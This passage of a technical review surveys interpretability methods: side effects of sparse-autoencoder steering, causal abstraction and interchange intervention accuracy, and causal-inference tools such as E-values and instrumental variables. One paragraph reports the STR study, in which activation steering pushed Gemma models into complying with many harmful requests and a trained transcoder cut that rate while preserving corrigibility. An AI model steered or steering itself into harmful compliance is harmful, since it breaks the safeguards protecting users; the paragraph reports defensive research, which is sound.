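*Z* lists the values of the *N* features, *G* contains the overlaps between their directions, *I* is what *G* would be without any overlap, *A* describes how the features determine the output, and μ is the average squared overlap. The first term inside the brackets is the misreading present before any edit, and the second is the spillover from the edit. In the toy network, for example, adding one unit of December raises the reading for Christmas by 0.6 and leaves the reading for feature 2 unchanged, so the squared spillover is 0.36.

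For a realistic dictionary, this limit is very loose. Miller and colleagues used 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions. For a dictionary of that size, the Welch bound implies that $(N-1)\mu$ is at least about 27, even if the overlaps are spread so evenly that a typical one is only 0.02. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities can never exceed 2, so the formula probably rules nothing out for large edits. A sparse autoencoder's encoder also ignores most small overlaps, whereas the theory's simple projections include them. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect less interference when there is less overlap, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much interference will remain.

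The bound also assumes that the dictionary contains every feature. The toy network's dictionary has two latents with perpendicular directions and no latent for Christmas, so both terms are zero and the bound implies perfect isolation. But ablating the December latent still changes what Christmas contributes, because the sum omits the overlap between December and Christmas.

### Swapping names in arithmetic problems

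In the name-swapping experiment described earlier, Miller and colleagues routed the whole activation through the dictionary halfway up the network, so no remainder could carry information around the dictionary. They found 12 latents for men's names and tried every swap of one name for another in 30 word problems, for a total of 3,960 trials.

The strongest penalty on overlapping directions raised the share of answers containing the new name by about 13 percentage points, but the side effects changed much less. For example, the share of the original answer's wording that was preserved, in order, after the swap rose only from 76.3% to 77.3%.

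Accuracy on the problems was about the same with and without the penalty. This is a weak test of isolation, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on the name of the person in it. A harder test would be to edit a feature that other parts of the answer depend on and check that only those parts change.

### Side effects on known concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement*, which found the spillover onto unrelated concepts described earlier, generated labeled sentences from a grammar that controlled voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). The study trained several kinds of dictionary on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and used probes at the models' last layer to measure each concept after steering.

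The dictionaries looked good by correlational standards. Most latents responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe needed at least ten latents before adding more stopped helping much. Latents this specific should have been safe to steer. The researchers also used gradient and activity instead of correlation to choose which latent to steer, so they avoided the selection mistake that Guo and colleagues describe.

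The study scored each edit's selectivity by dividing the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in unrelated ones. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of twelve combinations of model, dictionary type and training correlation. The sum covers up to nine values of the other concepts, so a score of 0.25 means a typical unrelated value changed by roughly half as much as the target. A few latents scored much higher, up to 2.74.

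All this steering used five times the latent's maximum activation, a strength at which Guo and colleagues' first-order predictions had mostly failed. So the scores may be a better guide to strong steering than to weaker edits.

When the researchers steered with two latents at once, the effect on a concept was very close to the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 between predicted and measured changes. They take this as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces, but if the later layers respond roughly linearly, the effects add even when the latents' directions overlap heavily, as December and Christmas do in the toy network just before its ReLU. The result is still useful for predicting the side effects of combined edits, because side effects measured one at a time can be added together.

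### Side effects on latents without labels

Counting how many latents change in a later layer gives a measure of an edit's side effects that doesn't require labels for the other concepts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) did this for 300 latents in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each edit added one latent's direction at the last token of a passage. Side effects were measured as the number of later latents that changed by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the output. This measure includes unlabeled latents, but it misses anything the later dictionary fails to reconstruct and covers only latents that are often active. It also counts changes that properly follow from the intended one.

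Duan then tried to predict these side effects before making any edit. A regression on easily computed statistics, such as how crowded the latent's direction is and how strongly it points at particular output words, ranked the latents fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 between predicted and measured counts. Using only statistics about the dictionary's geometry gave correlations of 0.51 in GPT-2 and 0.54 in Llama, but only 0.09 in Pythia. Overlap therefore helps explain side effects in some models but hardly at all in others, which fits the weak relation between the two that researchers found for general steering directions.

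A second measure shows hidden effect modification. Duan compared the change in output in each passage with the average change, using absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 if the output changes along the same line in every passage. On new passages, latents predicted to be clean scored 0.61 in GPT-2 and up to 0.88 in Pythia. In Gemma and Llama, every group of latents scored only about 0.2, meaning that the same vector changed the output in largely different ways when added to different passages. An average effect would describe few of those passages well, and something in the rest of the activation must account for the differences.

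Screening latents in advance helped somewhat. In Llama, latents predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral than those predicted to be messy (0.209 against 0.281), but were no more consistent across passages. In Pythia, the latents predicted to be clean were more consistent but did not have clearly less collateral. The best single predictor also differed between models, so each new model and dictionary needs its own measurements.

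### Choosing or training for smaller side effects

Another way to account for unlabeled features is to skip the dictionary and use the activations themselves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, study general steering directions instead of single latents. They define collateral damage as the expected squared change along all the directions that aren't the target. For an edit that turns *h* into *x*, this is

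$$(x - h)^\top \Sigma\, (x - h)$$

Ideally, Σ would summarize the directions of all the other features, but nobody has a complete list of them. Σ is instead estimated by averaging $hh^\top$ over the activations $h$ on ordinary text. A change is then penalized more along directions in which activations are usually large. Features that are active on this text affect the average even if nobody has labeled them.

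In Qwen2.5-14B, greater collateral damage was associated with lower accuracy on each of six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. These correlations are partly expected because the points came from steering at different strengths, and stronger steering would raise almost any measure of damage. Choosing edits to minimize the damage made little difference to accuracy. Across four models, this method's average score was within about a third of a percentage point of the score for a simple rotation toward the target, which ignores Σ.

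The choice of Σ may be one reason. Variance is a poor guide to causal influence, so a penalty based on typical activity would barely protect a rare feature, even if the output depended heavily on it.

Researchers can also train part of a model to tolerate steering. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced one MLP layer with a transcoder. They trained it so that steering would strengthen corrigibility, a stated willingness to accept correction, without changing the model's replies to harmful requests. The steering directions combined many latents. When steered with one common method, the original Gemma-3-4B complied with 42.46% of harmful requests from three datasets not used in training, and the version with the transcoder complied with 14.42%. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate fell from 34.97% to 12.91%.

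This large improvement carried over to new datasets, but those datasets all tested the kind of behavior that Yu and colleagues had chosen to protect. The training objective covers preservation under steering only for the examples supplied, so an unanticipated side effect could remain. As with the name-swapping experiment, the result also applies to a modified model and doesn't make the original any easier to edit.

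### The edit and the label

An edit can have few side effects without changing the property named in the latent's label. In one trial, Miller and colleagues replaced the latent for "Mike" with one whose automatically generated label was about aquarium capacity or the size of fish populations. The model then solved the same problem about a man named Aquaman, though a reader of the label might have expected fish tanks. The vector's effect depended on the context where the researchers inserted it.

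Latents that stand for single words are a simpler case, because there is little doubt about how to label them. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such latents in six models by comparing the latents' directions with each model's own vectors for words. Ablating these latents usually affected the word they are named for. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and dictionary, it lowered that word's logit significantly more than ablating other latents of similar strength did.

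However, removing the latent often didn't remove the word. Cho and colleagues checked whether a direct readout of the same layer still ranked the word within twice its former position after the ablation. It did for 96–98% of latents in the LlamaScope dictionaries, compared with 62–71% in GemmaScope dictionaries on two Gemma 2 models. But the models differ as well as the dictionaries, since the LlamaScope dictionaries belong to Llama-based models. Gemma-3-1B gives a fairer comparison because the researchers had two dictionaries for it, and the word stayed within that range for 91% of latents from one and 68% from the other.

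Ablating the latent from the first dictionary removed only that latent's contribution, and the rest of the activation still represented the word, so an analyst who used only that dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model hardly needs the feature. How much a single latent contributes depends partly on how the dictionary was trained, so an analyst should repeat the ablation before applying a conclusion from one dictionary to another.

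As with patching, the measured effect of the vector edit remains valid for the prompts tested despite all these problems. But unlabeled features can make it wrong to attribute that effect to the concept in the label. For example, when an analyst ablates the toy network's December latent on a text that mentions only Christmas, not December, the gradient correctly predicts the full 0.36 drop in the output.

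## Causal abstraction when most variables are left out

Probes, patches and edits each test a claim about one part of a network. Researchers often want to make a larger claim, that the network carries out a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a claim is true. An algorithm has a few variables, while a network computes thousands of numbers, so the claim leaves out most of the network. The theory defines exactly what it means to leave a variable out, so researchers can work out when doing so is safe.

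### Matching an algorithm to a network

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) illustrate the theory with the pair-matching task from the DAS experiments, where the answer is yes if the two objects match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level causal model is an obvious algorithm for this task. $B_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $B_2$ records whether the second pair matches, and the answer *C* is yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree.

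Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small network for the same task, with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$p_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad p_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

$$q_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad q_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The sum $p = p_1 + p_2$ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it isn't, and $q = q_1 + q_2$ does the same for the second pair. Four neurons in a second layer compute $\text{ReLU}(p - q)$, $\text{ReLU}(q - p)$, *p* and *q*. The output combines them:

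$$y = \text{ReLU}(|p - q| - 0.99p - 0.99q)$$

The answer is yes if *y* is 0. When *p* and *q* agree, *y* is 0, and when they differ, it is 0.01.

An alignment assigns parts of the network to variables of the algorithm and translates the values of those parts into values of the variables. Here, it assigns the neurons $p_1$ and $p_2$ to $B_1$, whose value is "equal" when the two neurons match. It assigns $q_1$ and $q_2$ to $B_2$, and *y* to *C*. It doesn't assign the second-layer neurons to any variable.

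A researcher tests the alignment with interchange interventions, which patch the neurons assigned to a variable and make the corresponding change in the algorithm. For example, in the base input (0, 0, 1, 0), only the first pair is equal, so the answer is no. In the source input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair is unequal. Copying $p_1$ and $p_2$ from the source makes *p* and *q* both 1, and the network's answer changes to yes. In the algorithm, setting $B_1$ to "unequal" makes it match $B_2$, so the answer is also yes.

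The general condition is

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L_i)) = \text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

*L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. "Solve" means running a model to compute all its variables. τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm with it. If the two sides match for every intervention that ω covers, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. They always match in this example, because any interchange intervention leaves *p* and *q* at 0 or 1.

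### What happens to unassigned variables

Geiger and colleagues describe the unassigned parts of a network as forgotten. Forgotten neurons stay in the network and can still change, so after a patch to $p_1$ and $p_2$, the second-layer neurons recompute their values as usual and carry the effect to the output. The algorithm replaces this stage with direct arrows from $B_1$ and $B_2$ to *C*, a step called marginalization.

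However, the algorithm doesn't predict the effects of interventions on the forgotten neurons. If both pairs are equal and someone sets the first of these neurons to 2, *y* becomes 2 and the answer changes to no. This doesn't refute the abstraction, because no intervention on the algorithm corresponds to setting that neuron.

Forgetting a variable is legitimate if the mechanisms that remain account for its influence. This is easy to arrange for neurons that depend only on the assigned ones. It takes more care when a forgotten neuron has its own route from input to output. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It computes

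$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = x_1 + x_2$$

and outputs half their sum. Forgetting $y_3$ changes the formula for the output to $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$. The simpler model is still exact, but only because it now has direct arrows from the inputs to the output. A model without those arrows would be wrong.

A researcher can also leave out every variable between input and output. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats a network's input–output pairs as a causal model with two variables, which is an abstraction of the network. That model is always correct, but it contains no information about how the network works, so any such information in an abstraction comes from the intermediate variables it keeps.

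### Lumping different values together

Most abstractions also merge values. The equality algorithm treats $(p_1, p_2) = (1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ as the same value, "unequal". This is safe because later neurons respond only to the sum.

Merging variables can produce an algorithm that fails under interventions. Geiger and colleagues simplify the number-comparing network further by merging $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one yes-or-no variable, "is $x_1$ at least as large as $x_2$?" The resulting algorithm outputs $x_1$ if the answer is yes and $x_2$ if it is no, which is correct on every ordinary input. They present it as an abstraction of the network, but the two disagree under an interchange intervention. Suppose the base input is (3, 5) and the source is (7, 4). Copying $y_1 = 3$ and $y_2 = 0$ into the base run makes the network output $\tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 0 + 8) = 5.5$, while the algorithm, with its variable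 set to yes, outputs 3. If the source is (6, 5) instead, the variable is again yes, but the network outputs 4.5, because its output depends on the size of the difference between the source's two numbers, which the merged variable omits.

This is an ambiguous manipulation, the problem Spirtes and Scheines described for total cholesterol. In the earlier example, the risk was 10% for HDL alone and 90% for LDL alone. A pill that raises LDL in 80% of patients and HDL in the rest would therefore produce a risk of 74%, while one that raises LDL in 20% and HDL in the rest would produce a risk of 26%.

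Work on abstracting causal models turned this problem into a formal requirement. Geiger and colleagues use a condition from Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), called an exact transformation, which requires all the detailed interventions that count as one high-level intervention to have the same high-level result. Total cholesterol doesn't meet this requirement. Beckers and Halpern (2019) considered a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables, and showed that some exact transformations don't have this form.

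A researcher can repair an ambiguous variable by splitting it, here into HDL and LDL, or by allowing only interventions that produce the same mix. The second option keeps the simple model but narrows what it covers. The equality network relies on the same kind of restriction, since its inputs are all 0 or 1. If its inputs could be any number, it could receive the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 200). Both pairs are unequal, so the correct answer would be yes. But *p* would be 1, *q* would be 200 and *y* would be $199 - 198.99 = 0.01$, so the network would answer no. The size of a difference is an unlabeled feature that matters whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other, and no test on inputs of 0 and 1 could reveal it.

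### When a forgotten variable is a common cause

An omitted variable can influence two variables that the algorithm keeps. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory because networks are deterministic, so this differs from ordinary hidden confounding. Every omitted activation is a function of the input. If the algorithm includes the whole input, omitting a common cause replaces it with direct arrows from the input to the variables it influenced, which leaves no hidden confounder.

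The problem returns when the high-level model replaces the input with a few named properties. Suppose a model of the toy network contains only December and the output *y*. For texts that don't mention December, the output is 0 or 0.4 depending on whether they mention Christmas, so it isn't a function of December alone and the model can't be exact. But on the sample of holiday letters and recipes, the common cause makes the model fit perfectly.

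Geiger and colleagues describe a more realistic model of this kind, for a classifier that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews. They start with variables for food quality, service quality, noise, ambiance and the rating, then remove all but food quality and the rating. In their deterministic version, the removed variables keep their default values, so the remaining arrow represents the effect of food quality on the rating at those values. In real reviews, good food and good service may occur together, which would confound a simple comparison of ratings.

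### Assigning features instead of neurons

Neurons often mix several features, so the theory also allows a change of coordinates. An invertible alignment map φ translates an activation into new coordinates without losing information. The researcher replaces some of these coordinates with their values from the source run, leaves the unassigned ones at their base values, and translates the result back. In DAS, φ is a rotation.

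Geiger and colleagues require that setting two different new coordinates gives the same result in either order, and that setting one coordinate twice gives the same result as the second setting alone. Removing overlapping directions by projection violates the first requirement. In the toy network, removing the component along December from the Christmas-only activation (0.6, 0.8), and then the component along Christmas, gives (−0.38, 0.29), but reversing the order gives (0, 0).

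If feature 2 is off, a linear map can separate the other two features with the earlier readout, $h_1 - 0.75h_2$ for December and $1.25h_2$ for Christmas. A rotation can't separate them because the December and Christmas directions aren't perpendicular. If all three features can be active, superposition guarantees that some will share coordinates, because there are only two.

A sparse autoencoder can represent more features, but it would be a valid translation only if it reconstructed every activation perfectly. Geiger and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders never do this in practice, so they provide only an approximate abstraction.

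Some features may also need curved coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models store the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix, which is a good reason to allow more flexible maps than rotations. But the paper's main result is that a map with unlimited flexibility can make any algorithm fit the network.

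### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, as tested by interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
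4. The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. Ignoring rounding, the second assumption holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random initial weights, as they also prove.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table, with a code in every coordinate that identifies the entire activation. This is possible because there are more real numbers than possible inputs. After a patch, the assigned coordinate identifies the source input and the leftover coordinates identify the base input. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activation not already in use, and the proof uses one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

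The patched network then behaves exactly as the algorithm predicts, but the answer comes from the map. The proof also depends on the unassigned coordinates, because without them a patch could erase the information about the base input that the map requires to look up the answer.

Such a map might be impossible to learn in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the flexible ones. In a three-layer network trained on the pair-matching task, rotations gave a much lower IIA at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the equality variables are easier to find early on. With a flexible map, IIA was close to 100% at every layer. Even before the three-layer network was trained, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

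They also tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, IIA was 100% in randomly initialized models of every size, even though these models couldn't do the task. The most flexible map also had an IIA near 100% throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

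Flexible maps can also hide the difference between competing algorithms. In one task, the third and fourth inputs had to match, and so did either the first and second or the fifth and sixth. An algorithm can check whether the third and fourth inputs match once, or include that condition in two separate checks. With rotations, the algorithm that checked it once had a higher IIA in the later layers, while the other algorithm's IIA fell to about 50%. With flexible maps, both had an almost perfect IIA nearly everywhere.

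The flexible maps didn't always succeed. In the pair-matching task, one algorithm stored the first object and did all the comparisons in the final step. Its IIA stayed around 50%, the chance level, with every kind of map. A flexible map could fit over 99% of a training set of 1,000 examples but no more than 55% of the full 1.28 million. The activations still distinguished all the inputs, so the map probably lacked the capacity to learn such a complicated lookup table. A low IIA can therefore mean that the search for a map failed rather than that the algorithm is wrong.

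The results also depended on the test examples. In the main experiments on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names that were not in the training sentences, they could no longer align the random model. The trained model still had a perfect IIA with a flexible map and a fairly high one with a rotation. A demanding test of generalization can therefore distinguish trained models from random ones, even without a limit on the map.

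### Do linear maps solve the problem?

One defense is to allow only linear maps, which can't implement the lookup table in the proof. Results from the 410-million-parameter model give this some support, since IIA with a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. But Sutter and colleagues also found that IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the rotation may have learned part of the task itself. A linear map may also miss any features that a network stores in curved form.

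*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find features that the network doesn't use. In its hypothetical example, a language model correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. An added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't change the model's behavior. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb.

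Suppose the neuron's activation is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the coordinate along the verb direction is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. With gender first, the activations are (−2, −1) for "The man" and (2, −1) for "The woman". Patching from "The woman" into "The man" along the direction halfway between the two axes adds (2, 2), which gives (0, 1). The model now predicts "are", which makes it look as if gender controls the verb.

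The effect resembles the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, but their patch relied on a dormant direction. This patch uses a direction the model normally uses to choose verbs, so a search for dormant directions would miss it.

Using the same sentence as both base and source would catch this mistake. Patching then changes nothing, so the model still continues "The woman" with "is", while the proposed algorithm predicts "are". But this check wouldn't help if the test sentences mentioned women only in the plural and men only in the singular, because the algorithm would then correctly predict the model's outputs both with and without patching.

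The problem also occurs in actual experiments. Sutter, Yao and colleagues ran DAS with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, and DAS found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Linear maps prevent the extreme case in which everything fits, but a high IIA with a linear map still doesn't show that the network uses the proposed variable.

Philosophers met a similar difficulty long before neural networks became common. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount early proposals that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's states. Many philosophers came to think this condition was too easy to satisfy because of "triviality arguments". Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest approaching the question through generalization and prediction. The experiment with new names supports this approach, although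 it tests only one kind of generalization. If an unlabeled feature stays the same in the new examples, those examples provide no evidence about its influence.

### What interchange intervention accuracy establishes

IIA is an average over a chosen set of base and source inputs. It is also weaker than the full abstraction condition because it compares only final outputs, not intermediate variables. An analysis can therefore get a perfect score and still make either of two errors from the toy network.

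In the sample of letters and recipes, assigning the whole activation to December gives the causal model "December causes a high output" an IIA of 100%, even though adding December to a recipe has no effect. IIA is also 100% if the variable is Christmas instead.

Suppose instead that every text mentions Christmas and half of them also mention December. We assign only the first entry of *h* to December, leave the second unassigned, and count an output above 0.7 as high. The output is 1.0 with December and 0.4 without it, and patching the first entry switches between these values, so IIA is again 100%. This time December does affect whether the output is high, but only in texts that mention Christmas. In texts that don't, the output is never high, and IIA falls to 50%.

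Including a few texts that don't mention Christmas would barely lower the score. If they make up 5% of the texts, and whether a text mentions Christmas is unrelated to whether it mentions December, IIA is still about 95%. An analyst might dismiss the missing 5% as noise, but it comes from a group of texts on which the algorithm is wrong. Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative from Beckers and colleagues (2019) that uses the largest error over all interventions instead of an average. That measure would reveal the failure, but only if the test included at least one text that doesn't mention Christmas.

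Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of limit to examining two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In the toy network, texts without Christmas serve the same purpose as the magnet.

A high IIA shows that, on inputs like those tested, swapping the chosen coordinates makes the network's output follow the algorithm. Researchers can establish this without knowing what the unassigned coordinates contain, because those coordinates keep their base values in every run. But a high IIA doesn't single out one algorithm or one location. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a fixed network and algorithm can have several valid alignments. To claim that the network normally computes the algorithm's variables, a researcher also needs evidence that the map didn't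 supply the answer, and tests that vary the features left out of the algorithm.

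## Drawing conclusions without naming every feature

Researchers can't deliberately vary a feature they haven't thought of, so their tests may never vary some of the features that an explanation leaves out. Epidemiologists and economists have the same problem with causes they can't measure, and they have developed ways to draw limited conclusions anyway. Most of these methods assume that the analyst has no access to the hidden variable. In a neural network, the analyst has the vector that contains the unlabeled feature, which makes some of the methods easier to apply and others largely unnecessary.

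### How strong would a hidden feature have to be?

*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) defines sensitivity analysis as the study of how an estimated effect would change if there were hidden confounders of different strengths. The classic case is smoking in the 1950s, when smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers. Some statisticians suspected a hidden cause, such as a gene that led people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued in 1959 that such a gene could explain the whole difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

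A newer measure, the E-value, assumes that the confounder is equally strongly associated with the exposure and the outcome, and gives the smallest strength that could explain the result. If *RR* is the ratio of the two risks,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR - 1)}$$

For smoking, this is about 17.5.

An analyst could calculate an E-value for a correlation inside a network. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the prompts on which some latent is active and 20% of the others. The ratio is 3 and the E-value is about 5.4. That would be fairly reassuring in medicine, where few known risk factors are so strong, but nobody has comparable background knowledge about features, and some of them almost always occur together. In the sample of holiday letters and recipes, the texts that mention December are exactly the ones that mention Christmas, so the relevant ratio is infinite.

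There seem to be no published sensitivity analyses for hidden confounding among a model's features. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) instead tests whether language models can calculate E-values and suggest confounders for observational studies.

In a network, the analyst can often measure the strength of the hidden part instead of guessing at it. Suppose the analyst of the toy network has a dictionary with a single latent, for December, and that its direction and value are both correct. The remainder is then

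$$e = h - z_1 d_1$$

which is (0, 0) for a recipe and (0.6, 0.8) for a letter. The analyst doesn't know that (0.6, 0.8) means Christmas, but can still do three things with it.

Researchers can hold the remainder fixed, so that an edit to December changes nothing else in the activation. They can also swap in the remainder from another input. If a letter keeps its own December value but takes a recipe's remainder, its activation becomes (1, 0) and its output falls from 1.0 to 0. This shows that something in the remainder is strong enough to explain the difference between letters and recipes, whereas an ordinary sensitivity analysis would show only that a hidden feature could explain it if it were strong enough.

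Finally, they can differentiate the output with respect to the remainder. On a letter, the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the remainder correctly predicts the fall of 1.0. Derivatives can therefore help find strong remainders with little computation, but a small derivative doesn't rule one out. On a recipe, the gradient is zero even though Christmas affects the output.

### Reporting a range

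Evidence that doesn't determine an effect exactly may still limit it to an interval. Statisticians call this partial identification. Suppose half of all patients take a drug and 80% of them recover. If everyone took it, the recovery rate would be between 40%, if none of the other patients recovered, and 90%, if all of them did. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) notes that researchers often narrow such intervals by assuming they know the causal graph.

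Guo and colleagues have applied the idea to model internals. Observed activations and outputs can leave an edit's effect completely undetermined, in which case the interval of possible effects is the whole number line. Assuming that the network's gradient changes slowly doesn't narrow the interval, because adding a constant slope in an unexplored direction doesn't affect how fast the gradient changes. A limit on the slope itself would narrow it, and an analyst with access to the network can measure the slope.

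The toy network shows how much this access is worth. Let $s = d_3 \cdot h - 0.6$ be the number that enters the ReLU. Adding December's direction raises it by 0.6, so the output changes by

$$\text{ReLU}(s + 0.6) - \text{ReLU}(s)$$

This difference is 0 if *s* is at most −0.6, *s* + 0.6 if *s* is between −0.6 and 0, and 0.6 if *s* is at least 0. The effect therefore lies between 0 and 0.6, whatever other features the activation contains. For texts in which feature 2 is off and the others are fully on or off, the effect is either 0 or 0.6, so its average over any collection of such texts lies between the two. Researchers should report this range along with any average.

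An analyst of a language model could try to derive a similar limit from the weights, but with dozens of layers the limit would probably be too wide to be useful. A more practical method is to make the same edit with many different remainders and report the smallest and largest effects. In the toy network, adding December has an effect of 0 with a recipe's remainder and 0.6 with a letter's, so the analyst can find both ends of the range without identifying Christmas.

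A sampled range can still miss rare cases. If only 1% of texts mention Christmas, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 300 texts, the chance falls to 5%.

The range also depends on how the analyst separates the labeled feature from the remainder. If they measure December by projecting onto $d_1$, a letter has a December value of 1.6 and a remainder of (0, 0.8). Changing December from 0 to 1.6 raises the output by 0.36 with a recipe's remainder and by 0.96 with a letter's. The resulting interval, 0.36 to 0.96, wrongly rules out an effect of zero, though it looks as cautious as the correct interval.

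The output also cannot confirm that the direction represents December. Adding (0, 0.75) to *h* raises *s* by 0.6 too, so this vector has exactly the same effect on every text as $d_1$, although it points along feature 2. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this problem is general, because many changes to an activation leave the output almost unchanged. Adding any of these changes to a steering vector gives a different vector with nearly the same effect. To support the label, a researcher needs other evidence, such as texts that differ only in December.

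### Unrecorded neurons and instrumental variables

Neuroscientists have worried about hidden common causes for much longer than interpretability researchers, because they usually record only a small share of an animal's neurons. If an unrecorded neuron drives two recorded ones, those two fire together even if neither affects the other. *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* calls this the common input problem and shows that it can persist however long the recording lasts. It proposes recording different subsets of neurons at different times, so that a neuron hidden in one recording appears in others.

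Another remedy is an instrumental variable, which changes the supposed cause but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) describes a well-known use in economics. Ability and family background affect both education and earnings, so simply comparing graduates with non-graduates is misleading. David Card used how close people lived to a college as the instrument, since it affects education but has no obvious direct link to earnings.

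The method makes three main assumptions:

1. The instrument affects the supposed cause.
2. It affects the outcome only through that cause.
3. It shares no causes with the outcome.

If *Z* is an instrument with two values, *X* the cause and *Y* the outcome, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=0]}$$

The denominator corrects for instruments that only sometimes work. If stimulation raises a neuron's chance of firing from 0.2 to 0.3, the change in the outcome is only a tenth of the effect of a spike.

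*Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber et al., 2023) applies this to experiments that make neurons respond to light. The light usually reaches many neurons at once. In the paper's simplest simulation, it stimulates neurons A and B, but only B drives a third neuron, C. Because A and B fire together, standard correlations make both appear to drive C. The light isn't a valid instrument for A, because it also affects C through B.

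Their solution uses the refractory period, the short time after a spike when a neuron can't fire again. Whether A is refractory when the light arrives is close to random, so they compare C's response when A is refractory with its response when A isn't. They also subtract C's activity before the stimulus to correct for differences in the state of the whole network. The combined method correctly distinguished the connected pair from the unconnected one. All the tests were on simulated neurons, where the true connections are known.

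*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for a whole fly brain, using randomly varying lasers as instruments. In a simulation of two unconnected neurons with a common hidden input, ordinary regression found a connection no matter how much data was used, while the instrumental estimate converged to zero. Convergence was very slow for a whole brain, which has around ten billion possible pairs of neurons. But only about 0.01% of pairs are in physical contact, and using the wiring diagram to favor those pairs made the estimates converge orders of magnitude faster.

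Most of this is unnecessary for activations in an artificial network, because the analyst can set any neuron directly. But one edit can change several features at once, just as a wide beam of light can affect several neurons. An instrument for a single feature would have to change that feature without changing its neighbours, and nobody has found an equivalent of the refractory period that does this.

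Editing the input at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an analyst tosses a coin to decide whether to add a sentence about December to each recipe, and one in five of the added sentences also mentions Christmas. The average output rises from 0 to 0.2 and the December feature goes from 0 to 1, so the instrumental estimate is 0.2, but the true effect of adding December to a recipe is 0. The coin toss satisfies the first and third assumptions but not the second.

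Kim and colleagues did use an instrument inside image classifiers. They studied adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Their instrument was the difference between the activations for the altered and original images at one layer:

$$Z = F_{\text{adv}} - F_{\text{natural}}$$

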